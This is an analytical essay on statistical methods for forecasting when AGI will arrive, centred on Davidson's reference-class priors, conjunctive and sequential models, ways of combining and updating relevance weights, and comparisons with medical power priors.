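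Under this rule, the near-term forecast rises with the number of problems. Davidson's estimated chance of AGI by 2036 goes from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Assuming no AGI by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 2.6%, 3.4% and 4.5%.

More problems raise the forecast here, although they lowered it before, because a project with several parts is very unlikely to finish early. With three problems at 1/61 each, the chance of solving all of them in 1957 was about 1 in 227,000, compared with 1 in 311 for the equivalent single problem. Over the first 50 years, the chance of success is 9% for the three problems and 14% for the single one. Both reach 24% by year 100, so the three problems are more likely than the single one to be solved in the second 50 years, which include 2036.

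The two calculations therefore start from different assumptions. Someone who has data on single problems and decides that AGI contains three of them should lower the forecast, here from 7.1% to 3.6%. Someone who already believes that AGI had a 24% chance of arriving within a century, and then decides that this is the chance of solving all three problems, should raise the forecast from 2.6% to 3.6%. Both end up with the same model and forecast. Davidson is in the second position because he had already allowed for complexity when he chose 1/300.

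He finds the conjunctive model slightly more realistic than the basic one, in which AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. In the conjunctive model, the annual chance starts very low, rises for several decades and then slowly declines. Even with 1,000 problems, it exceeds the annual chance in the basic model after 25 to 50 years. The field had passed that point by 2020, which is why the correction is upwards and smaller than a factor of two.

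The correction can instead lower the forecast if the forecaster fixes the chance over a much longer period. In an example from Davidson, the forecaster starts from 1/1000, assumes 100 independent problems, and holds the chance of AGI within 500 years fixed. This gives about 0.08% for AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 0.9% for a single problem at 1/1000. This in effect assumes that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work had almost no chance of producing it. Davidson thinks it would be reasonable to give this view some weight but unreasonable to be confident in it, given how often scientific fields achieve their aims.

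### When the problems come in order

So far we have assumed that researchers can work on all the problems at once. Some problems may have to wait until others are solved. For example, nobody could train a large neural network until computers were fast enough. In Davidson's sequential model, researchers must finish each step before starting the next, and they can complete at most one step per year. The difficulty of each step is still independent of the difficulty of the others.

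Early success is even less likely if researchers must solve the problems one after another. Two problems at 1/61 have a 39% chance of both being solved within a century if researchers can work on them at the same time, but only about a 31% chance if one has to follow the other.

When Davidson holds the 100-year chance fixed, he finds the same pattern in the sequential model as in the conjunctive model, only stronger. With ten steps, the sequential model's annual chance of AGI takes about 50 years to overtake the basic model's. The sequential model has no simple formula, so he simulated it, and the results are within about a factor of two of the basic model's after 50 years.

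The agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps are left. A forecaster who knows only that AGI has not been developed has to consider that just one step may remain. Davidson also rejects sequences so long that AGI could not have arrived by 2020, because he thinks nobody in 1956 had good grounds to believe in such a long sequence.

He leaves uncertainty about the number of problems for future work, though the simplest version is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought AGI equally likely to contain one, three or five independent problems at 1/61 each. Weighting the three forecasts for 2036 equally gives 4.1%. But 70 years without AGI are less surprising if there are more problems, so by the end of 2026 the probabilities should be 20% for one problem, 37% for three and 42% for five. Weighting by these probabilities gives 3.5%, slightly below the forecast for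 exactly three problems.

### Forecasts that multiply many steps

Some published forecasts estimate each step directly instead of using reference classes. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, multiplies ten probabilities to get 0.4%. Its target is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is harder to achieve than AGI in Davidson's sense because it includes physical work.

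| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are available at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
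| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The usual criticism of such forecasts is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people are comfortable giving an uncertain step a moderate probability, and the product of enough moderate probabilities is always tiny. Small errors also compound. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance but a forecaster says 70%, the product is 3% instead of 11%.

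Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but reply that they estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, their 46% for chips and power is much higher than it would be in a world without good algorithms, because good algorithms would give companies a strong reason to build factories. This is the correct way to multiply linked steps. If three problems are always solved together or not at all, and the first has a 7.1% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three is 7.1% × 100% × 100% = 7.1%.

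The rule is sound, but people may not apply it well. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened, and then ask what else would be different there. They can easily adjust their estimate too little. One critic compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That method gives 3% when the correct answer is 50%. It ignores that a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another, just as very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

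The same critic later conceded that the estimate of running costs allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain, so the forecast does account for this kind of compensation. He still found it unclear what the probabilities for the first two steps meant if the third already covered how good the algorithms would be. When steps overlap like this, a forecaster can easily count the same difficulty twice and underestimate the probability of AGI.

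Another objection is that the last five steps, which cover derailments such as wars and pandemics, can't matter if the first five have all happened by 2043, because AGI would already exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that derailments would come earlier and delay the technical steps. That works only if the technical probabilities assume a world without such disruptions. Otherwise, the last five steps count the disruptions twice. However, this objection can't change the result by much, because removing all five derailments would raise the forecast only to 1.1%, the product of the first five probabilities.

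The size of the individual probabilities matters more. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, and raising it to 79% would lift the forecast from 0.4% to 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the forecast could exceed 10% only if the probabilities were unreasonably high. But few people can reliably tell a 58% chance from a 79% one for events that have never happened, so the product deserves much less confidence than its small size suggests. One check is to merge several steps and estimate them as one. If someone directly estimates a 5% chance of completing all five technical steps but gets 1.1% by multiplying, they have to explain the difference before using either number.

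Splitting can also make an event look too likely. If a forecaster lists ten routes to AGI, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%, even though the routes may all fail for the same reason. Davidson suggests modelling alternative routes alongside component problems but doesn't do so, and the effect could be large. Suppose each of three independent problems has two independent routes to a solution, each with a first-trial probability of 1/61. The second route raises the chance of solving one problem within a century from 62.5% to 86%. The chance of solving all three is then 63%, about the same as for one problem with one route.

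## Combining the classes into one estimate

After deriving an estimate from each class and correcting those that describe single problems, a forecaster still has several first-trial probabilities that disagree. Combining them into one forecast requires a relevance weight for each class. "Relevance weight" can mean two things, and the same weights give different forecasts depending on which meaning the forecaster uses.

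### Two meanings of a relevance weight

A weight can be treated as a probability. Giving mathematical conjectures a weight of 20% then means believing there is a 20% chance that AGI is about as hard as a typical conjecture. The weights must add up to 100% because the classes are rival answers to a single question.

A weight can also measure how much information to borrow from a class. Someone who gives conjectures a 20% weight of this kind thinks each one provides a fifth as much information about AGI as a comparable project would, so 100 conjectures count as 20 cases. These weights don't have to sum to 100%. Two classes could both be fully relevant, and finding a third would add information without lowering the weights of the first two.

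The difference matters most when classes disagree. Suppose one class gives 1/300 and another 1/61, each could be off by a factor of two, and the forecaster trusts them equally. If the weights are probabilities, the forecaster puts half their probability near each estimate. If the two estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity, their errors partly cancel, and the best combined estimate is 1/135, give or take a factor of 1.6. The forecaster then favors a value that neither class gave, with more confidence than either class alone would justify.

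That is reasonable for two thermometers in the same room, but harder to defend for AGI, where the classes mostly reflect competing ideas about what kind of project it is. If AGI is like the central goal of a scientific field, data on single computer science problems shouldn't move the estimate halfway towards 1/61. Treating weights as probabilities therefore suits AGI better, though borrowing is also useful for setting how firmly to hold each estimate.

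### Bounds, point estimates and informal triangulation

Several of Davidson's constraints are bounds, and averaging a bound with a point estimate can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster has an estimate of 1/300 from one class and a ceiling of 1/100 from another. Averaging them gives 1/150, which raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to 4.4%, even though the ceiling was an argument against high estimates and 1/300 was already below it. Similarly, averaging 1/300 with a floor of 1/3000 lowers the forecast to 1.6%, although the floor was an argument against going too low.

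A bound should rule out some values, or at least make them less likely, without affecting the rest. Davidson does something like this informally when he compares the constraints and looks for values that fit most of them reasonably well. Taken literally, his bounds allow every value between 1/3000 and 1/130, if we use the more cautious cap from technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020. That range includes the estimates of 1/300 and 1/170 but not the optimistic 1/50.

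His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100. This raises the floor and puts the top slightly above the ceiling of 1/130, which fits his view that every constraint is only suggestive. He leans towards the higher end and would pick about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to name one number.

Davidson also argues against high first-trial probabilities by considering the chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave impossibility a 20% chance and, if AGI was possible, used a first-trial probability of 1/10. After 64 years of failure, they should give impossibility a 67% chance. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 it would be 29%, and with 1/300 only 23%. Davidson finds the large increases implausible and takes them as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak one to stay below 1/100.

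He says he didn't find a precise formula useful for combining the four classes. That is understandable, since a formula would treat a rough figure like 1/130 as exact. But readers can't see how he got from the four constraints to 1/300, so someone who thinks conjectures deserve more weight than he gives them can't tell how much to change the estimate. Explicit weights would let them work that out, even if the weights were guesses.

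### Three ways to average

Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 70% to the point estimate of 1/300 from technologies that scientific fields pursue, 20% to the 1/170 from conjectures, and 10% to the invented 1/61 from hard computer science problems. The forecaster can average these estimates in at least three ways.

| What the forecaster averages | Combined first-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2026 |
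|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | 1/194 | 3.7% |
| Their logarithms | 1/228 | 3.3% |
| The values of N (300, 170 and 61) | 1/250 | 3.0% |

Averaging the probabilities gives more influence to the classes with higher probabilities. Hard computer science problems have 10% of the weight here but contribute 32% of the total. If the weights are probabilities, 1/194 is still the right chance of success in 1957, but it shouldn't be carried forward to 2027, because 70 years of failure should also have changed the weight the forecaster gives each class.

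Borrowing virtual trials from each class leads to averaging the values of N. Suppose the forecaster borrows 0.7 of a virtual success from the technologies, with 210 virtual trials; 0.2 from the conjectures, with 34 trials; and 0.1 from the computer science problems, with 6.1 trials. The total is one success in about 250 trials. The first-trial probability depends only on the ratios of the weights, while their sum is the number of virtual successes. Borrowing twice as much from every class leaves the estimate at 1/250 but makes it harder to shift, and raises the forecast to 3.4%. Borrowing half as much lowers the forecast to 2.5%.

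Averaging the logarithms of the estimates is appropriate if they are noisy measurements of the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

These rules give similar answers because the three estimates are fairly close together. Suppose the forecaster adds the class of extremely hard ancient ambitions, with an estimate of 1/10,000 and a weight of 10%, and reduces the other weights to make room. Averaging the probabilities then gives 3.4%, averaging the logarithms gives 2.4%, and averaging the values of N gives 0.8%. "Took a weighted average" is therefore an incomplete description of a forecaster's method, because the choice of which quantity to average can change the result by a factor of four.

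### Updating the weights

If the weights are probabilities, the forecaster can keep all three estimates as a mixture instead of combining them into a single first-trial probability. The forecaster can then update the weight on each estimate to account for the years without AGI.

Each estimate implies a probability, judged in 1956, that AGI would still not exist at the end of 2026. With N = 61 that probability was 46%, so the lack of AGI is mildly surprising for anyone who believed that estimate. With N = 300 it was 81%. The forecaster multiplies each estimate's initial weight by its probability, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

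| Class | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by end of 2026 | Updated weight | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that scientific fields pursue (1/300) | 70% | 81% | 75% | 2.6% |
| Conjectures (1/170) | 20% | 71% | 19% | 4.0% |
| Hard computer science problems (1/61, invented) | 10% | 46% | 6% | 7.1% |

Weighting the last column by the updated weights gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With equal initial weights, the chance is 4.2%. Dropping hard computer science problems and keeping the weights of the other two classes in proportion gives 2.9%.

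Using the 70 failures both within each class and in the weights is not double counting. Within a class, such as the conjectures, they are evidence about how hard AGI is if it belongs to that class, while in the weights they are evidence about whether it belongs there at all.

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain why the weights need to be updated. God flips a coin. If it lands heads, each press of the button has a 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it lands tails, each press has a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. Someone then presses the button and hears nothing. Silence is much more likely after tails than after heads, so the chance of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. Someone who kept the weights at 50% would still put the chance of a pop at 40.5% after a thousand silent presses.

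Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. In another version of the story, either every press has a 50% chance of making a sound or the button can't make one at all. Alex gives each possibility 50% and never changes these weights, so Alex must think there is at least a 50% chance of never hearing a sound. But Alex also gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing one within the first three presses. These can't both be true, and someone who bet on them could lose money whatever happened. If Alex updated after each silent press, the chance of a sound within three presses would be 44%, and the contradiction would disappear. Davidson admits he first thought that updating was optional and that fixed weights might even be better.

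Updating the weights matters more when the classes imply very different probabilities for what has happened so far. In the three-class example, it makes little difference, since leaving the weights at 70%, 20% and 10% would give 3.4% instead of 3.2%. The effect is much larger in an example from Davidson, where the forecaster starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Fixed weights then give a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036, if there was none by 2020. Updating cuts this to 5.4%, because the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to about 7%.

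The initial weights have to be ones that a person could have held in 1956. The update already takes the long wait for AGI into account, so a forecaster who gives hard computer science problems a low initial weight because 1/61 makes that wait look odd is counting it twice. Nobody choosing weights today can forget that AGI didn't arrive in the 1970s, so the best they can do is justify each weight without mentioning it.

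A mixture can also handle bounds. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the ceiling of 1/130, from developments that transformed work and society, applies to AGI. If it applies, 1/61 is impossible, and its 10% weight is split between the other two classes in proportion to their weights. If it doesn't apply, the weights stay the same. On average, the initial weight on 1/61 falls from 10% to 5%, and the forecast falls from 3.2% to 3.0%. As it should, a ceiling handled this way can lower the forecast but never raise it.

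Davidson uses a mixture to combine different definitions of a trial, and includes a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. He could have combined the reference classes in the same way, and it seems a pity that he didn't, since he considers the first-trial probability the most important input.

### Doubt about relevance itself

So far the weights have divided belief among the three classes, which assumes that AGI must resemble one of them. A cautious forecaster will doubt this, and one way to express the doubt is to use fewer virtual successes, an idea Davidson credits to his reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

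With N = 300, going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the forecast for 2036 from 2.6% to 2.2%. The added doubt lowers the forecast because 70 years of failure have already ruled out much of the chance that AGI is easier than the class suggests, leaving mostly the chance that it is very hard. The probability that AGI would take more than 10,000 years of effort rises from 3% to 12%.

Part of this drop comes from holding the first-trial probability fixed. A forecaster whose evidence concerns a longer period should instead hold the chance for that period fixed. In Davidson's example, a forecaster thinks AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving within a century, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success and about 1/50 with half of one. Moving from one virtual success to half of one then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, if there was none by 2020,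 from 8.9% to 8.0%. If the forecaster had left the first-trial probability at 1/100, the chance would have fallen to 6.4%.

In a mixture, the number of virtual successes should reflect only the uncertainty within each class. The spread between 1/300 and 1/61 already represents the disagreement between classes, so lowering the number of virtual successes because the classes disagree would count the same uncertainty twice. A mixture also reacts more strongly to failure than a single estimate does, and Davidson found that about 0.2 extra virtual successes would offset this.

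Using fewer virtual successes still leaves the estimate centred on the same first-trial probability. Because every class could be the wrong comparison, the forecaster can reserve some weight for a much wider distribution. Suppose 20% of the initial weight goes to a catch-all distribution in which 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and 1/10,000 are equally likely, and the three classes share the other 80% in the same proportions as before. By the end of 2026 the weight on the catch-all falls to 18%, and the forecast is 3.0%, compared with 3.2% without it. A forecaster who rejected all three classes and used only the catch-all would still get 2.1%.

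These results depend on where the catch-all ends, even though they look stable. The reference classes can't settle where it should end, because the catch-all is meant for the case where they don't apply. Extending it to 1/1,000,000 would lower the forecast, and leaving out 1/10,000 would raise it. Putting weight on AGI being impossible is the extreme version of extending the catch-all. In the three-class example, a 10% initial weight on impossibility grows to 13% and lowers the forecast to 2.8%.

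### How medical statisticians discount old trials

Medical researchers often face a similar problem when they run a new trial and have data from an old one, but the patients or the standard of care may have changed. Ignoring the old trial wastes information, and treating its patients as if they were in the new trial can bias the result. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods for giving the old data partial weight.

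Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed one of them, the power prior, in 2000. The likelihood of the old data measures how well each possible value of the unknown quantity explains them. A power prior raises this likelihood to a power between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior.

With a = 0 the old trial has no influence, and with a = 1 each old patient counts as much as a new one. For values in between, n old patients count as roughly a × n new ones. Chen and colleagues apply this weighting to two trials of the drug interferon in people with high-risk melanoma. The older trial had 262 patients and showed a larger benefit than the newer one, which had 426. With a = 0.5, the 262 older-trial patients count as about 131.

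This is the borrowing sense of a relevance weight, and it translates directly into virtual successes. Suppose mathematicians had resolved 100 conjectures over a combined 17,000 years of waiting, a rate of 1/170 per year. With a = 1, this dataset would supply 100 virtual successes, and 70 years without AGI would lower the estimate only from 1/170 to 1/171. With a = 0.01, it would supply one success in 170 trials, which is Davidson's formula with N = 170 and one virtual success. His usual setting would thus discount this dataset by 99%, which is about right for someone who doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture.

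The hard part is choosing the power, which sets how much to borrow from old data. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says the right amount has been an open question since the method appeared. It derives an answer for one way of scoring predictions. Under that answer, researchers should pool old data with new data without any discount if the two are fully compatible, though finding out whether they are requires new data.

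Another approach, the normalized power prior, treats the power as unknown and estimates it together with everything else. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) proves that this method discounts old data even when they match the new. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) shows that, for a broad family of models, the estimated power goes to zero as the data grow if there is any discrepancy between old and new, but doesn't go to one if they agree perfectly. So even when both datasets include many patients, they are a poor guide to the exact size of a borrowing weight.

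With several old trials, each can have its own power. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version in which the powers differ between trials but come from a common distribution, so evidence about one trial's relevance also informs estimates of the others' relevance. This is the closest medical counterpart to weighting several reference classes.

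The robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses weights as probabilities instead. It combines a prior based on the old trials with a vague prior that does not use them. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* interprets the weight on the vague prior as the probability that the old trials conflict with the new one. As with the three classes, updating multiplies each weight by how well its prior predicted the new data, then rescales the weights.

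The vague part can't be used unchanged for AGI. For outcomes that either happen or don't, statisticians can use the uniform distribution, which makes every response rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. That is harmless for a drug that might help 20% or 60% of patients, but it is also Laplace's starting point, which gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. If the 20% catch-all in the earlier example were uniform, 70 years without AGI would shrink its weight to less than 0.5%, leaving the forecaster almost no protection against having chosen the wrong classes.

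### What AGI lacks

In a medical trial, researchers can compare the new patients' outcomes with those from earlier trials. Suppose the old trials carry as much information as 100 patients with a 30% response rate, and the researchers give them a weight of 80%, with the other 20% on a uniform prior. If 30 of 100 new patients respond, the weight on the old trials rises to 96%. If 60 respond, it falls to 0.2%. The final weight therefore depends mostly on the new patients' outcomes, even though the initial 80% was a guess.

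AGI forecasters can update the weights only on the years that have passed without AGI. In the example with the catch-all, 70 such years raised the combined weight on the three classes from 80% to 82%. The change was small because the classes had given this outcome a 75% chance and the catch-all had given it 66%. Updating is still correct, but the final weights are mostly the ones the forecaster chose at the start.

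Researchers can also check partway through a trial whether an old control group is relevant. According to *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, Schmidli and colleagues suggested comparing the old and new control groups at an interim stage and recruiting fewer new controls if the two groups agree. A research programme aiming at AGI has no control group, and forecasters can't partly observe its duration the way researchers can observe a trial's first 50 patients.

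Some of the medical methods do work before any outcomes are known. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* describes extrapolating from one group of patients to another when researchers know enough about how the disease, the drug and the response differ between them. Researchers can also match patients on their characteristics at the start of a trial. Chen and colleagues did this with two HIV trials, keeping only the 103 of the older trial's 822 patients who best resembled the 183 in the newer one.

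A forecaster could likewise weight individual technologies instead of whole classes, using features such as the size of the research effort and the type of goal. But there are only 11 technologies, not 822, and matching adjusts only for recorded differences. Chen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better at delivering the same standard treatment, so patients treated earlier can do worse than recent ones whose recorded characteristics are identical. Research has also changed over time, so a technology that took 75 years from a start in 1850 might match AGI on every recorded feature and still be a poor guide to how long the same work takes with modern laboratories and computers.

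## How far relevance judgements move the forecast

Relevance weights affect the forecast only by changing the first-trial probability, or the spread of first-trial probabilities in a mixture. The forecast's sensitivity to that input therefore limits how much the weights can matter. Davidson thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3000 would be hard to justify.

| First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2026 | Effect of doubling the first-trial probability on the later forecast |
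|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | × 1.24 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | × 1.39 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | × 1.66 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | × 1.86 |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | × 1.95 |

The last column follows from the formula, which for the later forecast is 10/(N + 79). Doubling the first-trial probability halves N but does not change the 79, which depends only on how many years have passed and how many remain. With N = 3000, the denominator falls from 3079 to 1579, so the forecast nearly doubles. With N = 50, the denominator falls only from 129 to 104.

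In percentage points, the pattern is reversed. Going from 1/3000 to 1/1000 almost triples the forecast but adds only 0.6 points, while going from 1/100 to 1/50 adds 2.2 points. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI will usually care more about the change in percentage points, and so will care more about whether the classes that suggest high values are relevant.

In the toy example, discounting hard computer science problems lowered only the top of the range. It fell from 11% to 9% in Davidson's version, and from 7.1% to 5.6% when counting from the end of 2026.

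Small changes in the weights have very little effect on the forecast. In a mixture, moving ten percentage points of updated weight from one class to another changes the forecast by a tenth of the gap between the two classes' forecasts. That is about 0.1 percentage points if one class's estimate is 1/300 and the other's is the 1/170 from mathematical conjectures, and only 0.7 points even if the estimates are 1/1000 and 1/50. It is therefore rarely worth arguing at length about whether a class deserves 20% or 30%, though it can be worth doing so about whether to include a class with an extreme estimate.

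### Virtual successes and the start date

The other settings of the basic formula matter mainly when the first-trial probability is high. All the forecasts below assume no AGI by the end of 2026.

| Setting changed | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one virtual success, start in 1956) | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Two virtual successes | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
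| Start in 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Start in 1945 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Start in 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Virtual successes and the start date both change how much past failures lower the estimate. Someone who expected AGI to take about a thousand years learns little from 70 years without it. With a starting estimate of 1/1000 per year, those failures lower the forecast only from 0.99% to 0.93%, so changing how much they count has almost no effect.

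Choosing a start date is also a relevance judgement, because it determines which past failures count as evidence about AGI's chances today. Davidson considers 2000 because that was roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use. He also considers 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

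One could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year since then counts equally, the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. If years count in proportion to technological progress, as Davidson prefers, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 3.1%, not far below the 4.2% from starting in 1956.

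### Counting researchers or computing power

When Davidson bases trials on researcher-years instead of calendar years, he treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI as any other. A fast-growing field therefore has more trials each year.

He set the first-trial probability so that a typical field would get the same forecast as before. For the typical field, he used a growth rate of 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI, he used about 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. One year of AI research then counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The central forecast rises from 4% to 8%, or from 2.6% to about 5.0% when counting from the end of 2026.

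If the fields behind the 11 successful technologies grew as fast as AI, their completion times already reflect fast growth, and this adjustment would count it twice. With an expected growth rate of 8.6%, Davidson's forecast is 5.1% instead of 8%. A forecaster who uses researcher-years therefore needs to know how quickly effort grew in each class, as well as how long development took.

Defining trials by computation raises the forecast further. A trial is then a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson needed a way to convert between research and computation. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total AI researcher-years doubled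 roughly once. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He admits that someone isolated since 1956 couldn't have used this evidence.

The exchange rate between research and computation matters about as much as the choice of reference class. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year and $100 million spent on the largest training run by 2036, the forecast is 13% if one doubling of research is worth one doubling of computation, 7.0% if it is worth five, and 4.4% if it is worth ten.

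Other versions of the calculation start from biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Another uses the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of animal evolution instead. The biological versions give estimates between 12% and 22%, and averaging them with the research-based version gives Davidson's central estimate of 15%.

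| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, given that there was none by 2020. The low, central and high columns use first-trial probabilities of about 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 per calendar year, but they also use different forecasts of how fast research and computation will grow. The start date matters more when trials are researcher-years than when they are calendar years, because more researcher-year trials have failed since 1956 and a later start excludes most of them.

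Relevance judgements can matter less when trials are defined by computation. With an exchange rate of one and $100 million spent by 2036, raising the starting probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast from 8.6% to 15%. When trials are calendar years, the same change multiplies the forecast by six. Under the computation definition, the reference classes still affect the starting probability, but it matters less because so many trials have already failed.

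### How the spending assumptions have held up

Davidson assumed that by 2036 the most expensive training run would cost $100 million in his conservative case, $1 billion in his central case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. The most expensive run he knew of in 2020, which trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million.

Spending has grown much faster than the central case assumed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that companies were already training models that cost about $1 billion. These are executives' round figures and may include more than computation. Even so, spending seems to have reached the level the central case assumed for 2036 about ten years early.

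The formula doesn't necessarily support raising the forecast in response. Past spending bought trials that failed, and the forecast for the next ten years depends on how much further computation grows. With an exchange rate of five, a tenfold increase in computation counts for about 11 years of research in a typical field. Spending paths can then be compared using a first-trial probability of 1/300 and assuming, as Davidson expected, that the price of computation falls steadily.

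If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would be 5.5% if spending had been rising smoothly towards $1 billion in 2036. If spending had already reached $1 billion by 2026, the chance would be 2.5% with no further growth and 6.3% with growth to $100 billion by 2036. The early arrival of billion-dollar training runs therefore raises the forecast only if spending keeps growing quickly.

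### Davidson's overall forecast

For his central estimate, Davidson gives each of the three definitions of a trial an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. After updating, he gets about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

In a summary of the work, Open Philanthropy presents the estimate in two stages. The first uses the four reference classes and treats AI as a typical research field, which gives 4%, with a range of 1% to 9%. The second allows for how fast the number of researchers and the amount of computation are growing, which doubles the 4%.

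The ends of the 1% to 18% range depend on other inputs as well as relevance judgements. For the low end, Davidson lowers the first-trial probability to 1/1000, leaves out computation and gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible. For the high end, he raises the first-trial probability to 1/100, puts most of the weight on researchers and computation, and mostly uses late start dates. He calls both ends quite extreme because each is cautious or bold about several independent inputs at once. He doesn't say how likely the answer is to fall inside the range, so it isn't a confidence interval.

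Davidson also considers the case where AGI has not arrived by 2025, which someone in 2021 might have predicted from the state of AI. His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 then falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Together, these figures imply a 3.6% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2025, which is nearly half the total for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. Those first five years have now passed, so the 8% includes probability that no longer applies.

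### One number or a range?

Someone who doubts the relevance of every class could still average the forecasts into a single figure. Two of the three sets of academics who reviewed Davidson's work before publication questioned whether a single figure was appropriate.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called it "the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will be developed" he had seen, but wouldn't bet money on the conclusions. He was uncomfortable representing the uncertainty with a single probability measure. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, though we know far more about the first. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a 4% forecast whether it rests on hundreds of close comparisons or a few doubtful ones.

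Halpern would keep a set of probability measures, each with its own weight, and choose the action that minimises weighted expected regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative. Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that combining the measures is fine for someone who maximises expected utility. He illustrated the difference with an invented decision about investing in AI safety.

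Suppose investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted measures, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far away. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected utility doesn't invest. Someone who minimises the worst possible regret does invest, because the regret from investing is at most 1, if AGI is far away, while the regret from not investing could be 2, if AGI is near.

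Halpern's rule keeps the measures separate, which preserves information about their disagreement, but its recommendation still depends on relevance judgements because someone has to weight each measure. If the measure on which AGI is near has less than half the weight of each of the others, its weighted regret falls below 1, and the rule also recommends not investing.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of the result, which was 7.3% in the version they read. They thought a wider range was appropriate, given how vague the inputs were. They also distinguished two things a range could mean. It could contain several precise probabilities, any of which a reasonable person might hold, or the evidence might be so poor that nobody should hold a precise probability and the belief itself should be a range.

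The first reading fits doubts about relevance better. Two people can reasonably weigh the same classes differently, and each can still calculate a forecast. Suppose they agree that 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000 are the only plausible values and that each deserves an initial weight of at least 20%. Whatever weights they choose within those limits, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 lies between 1.9% and 3.7%. A forecaster who has to make a decision can still use one number from that range.

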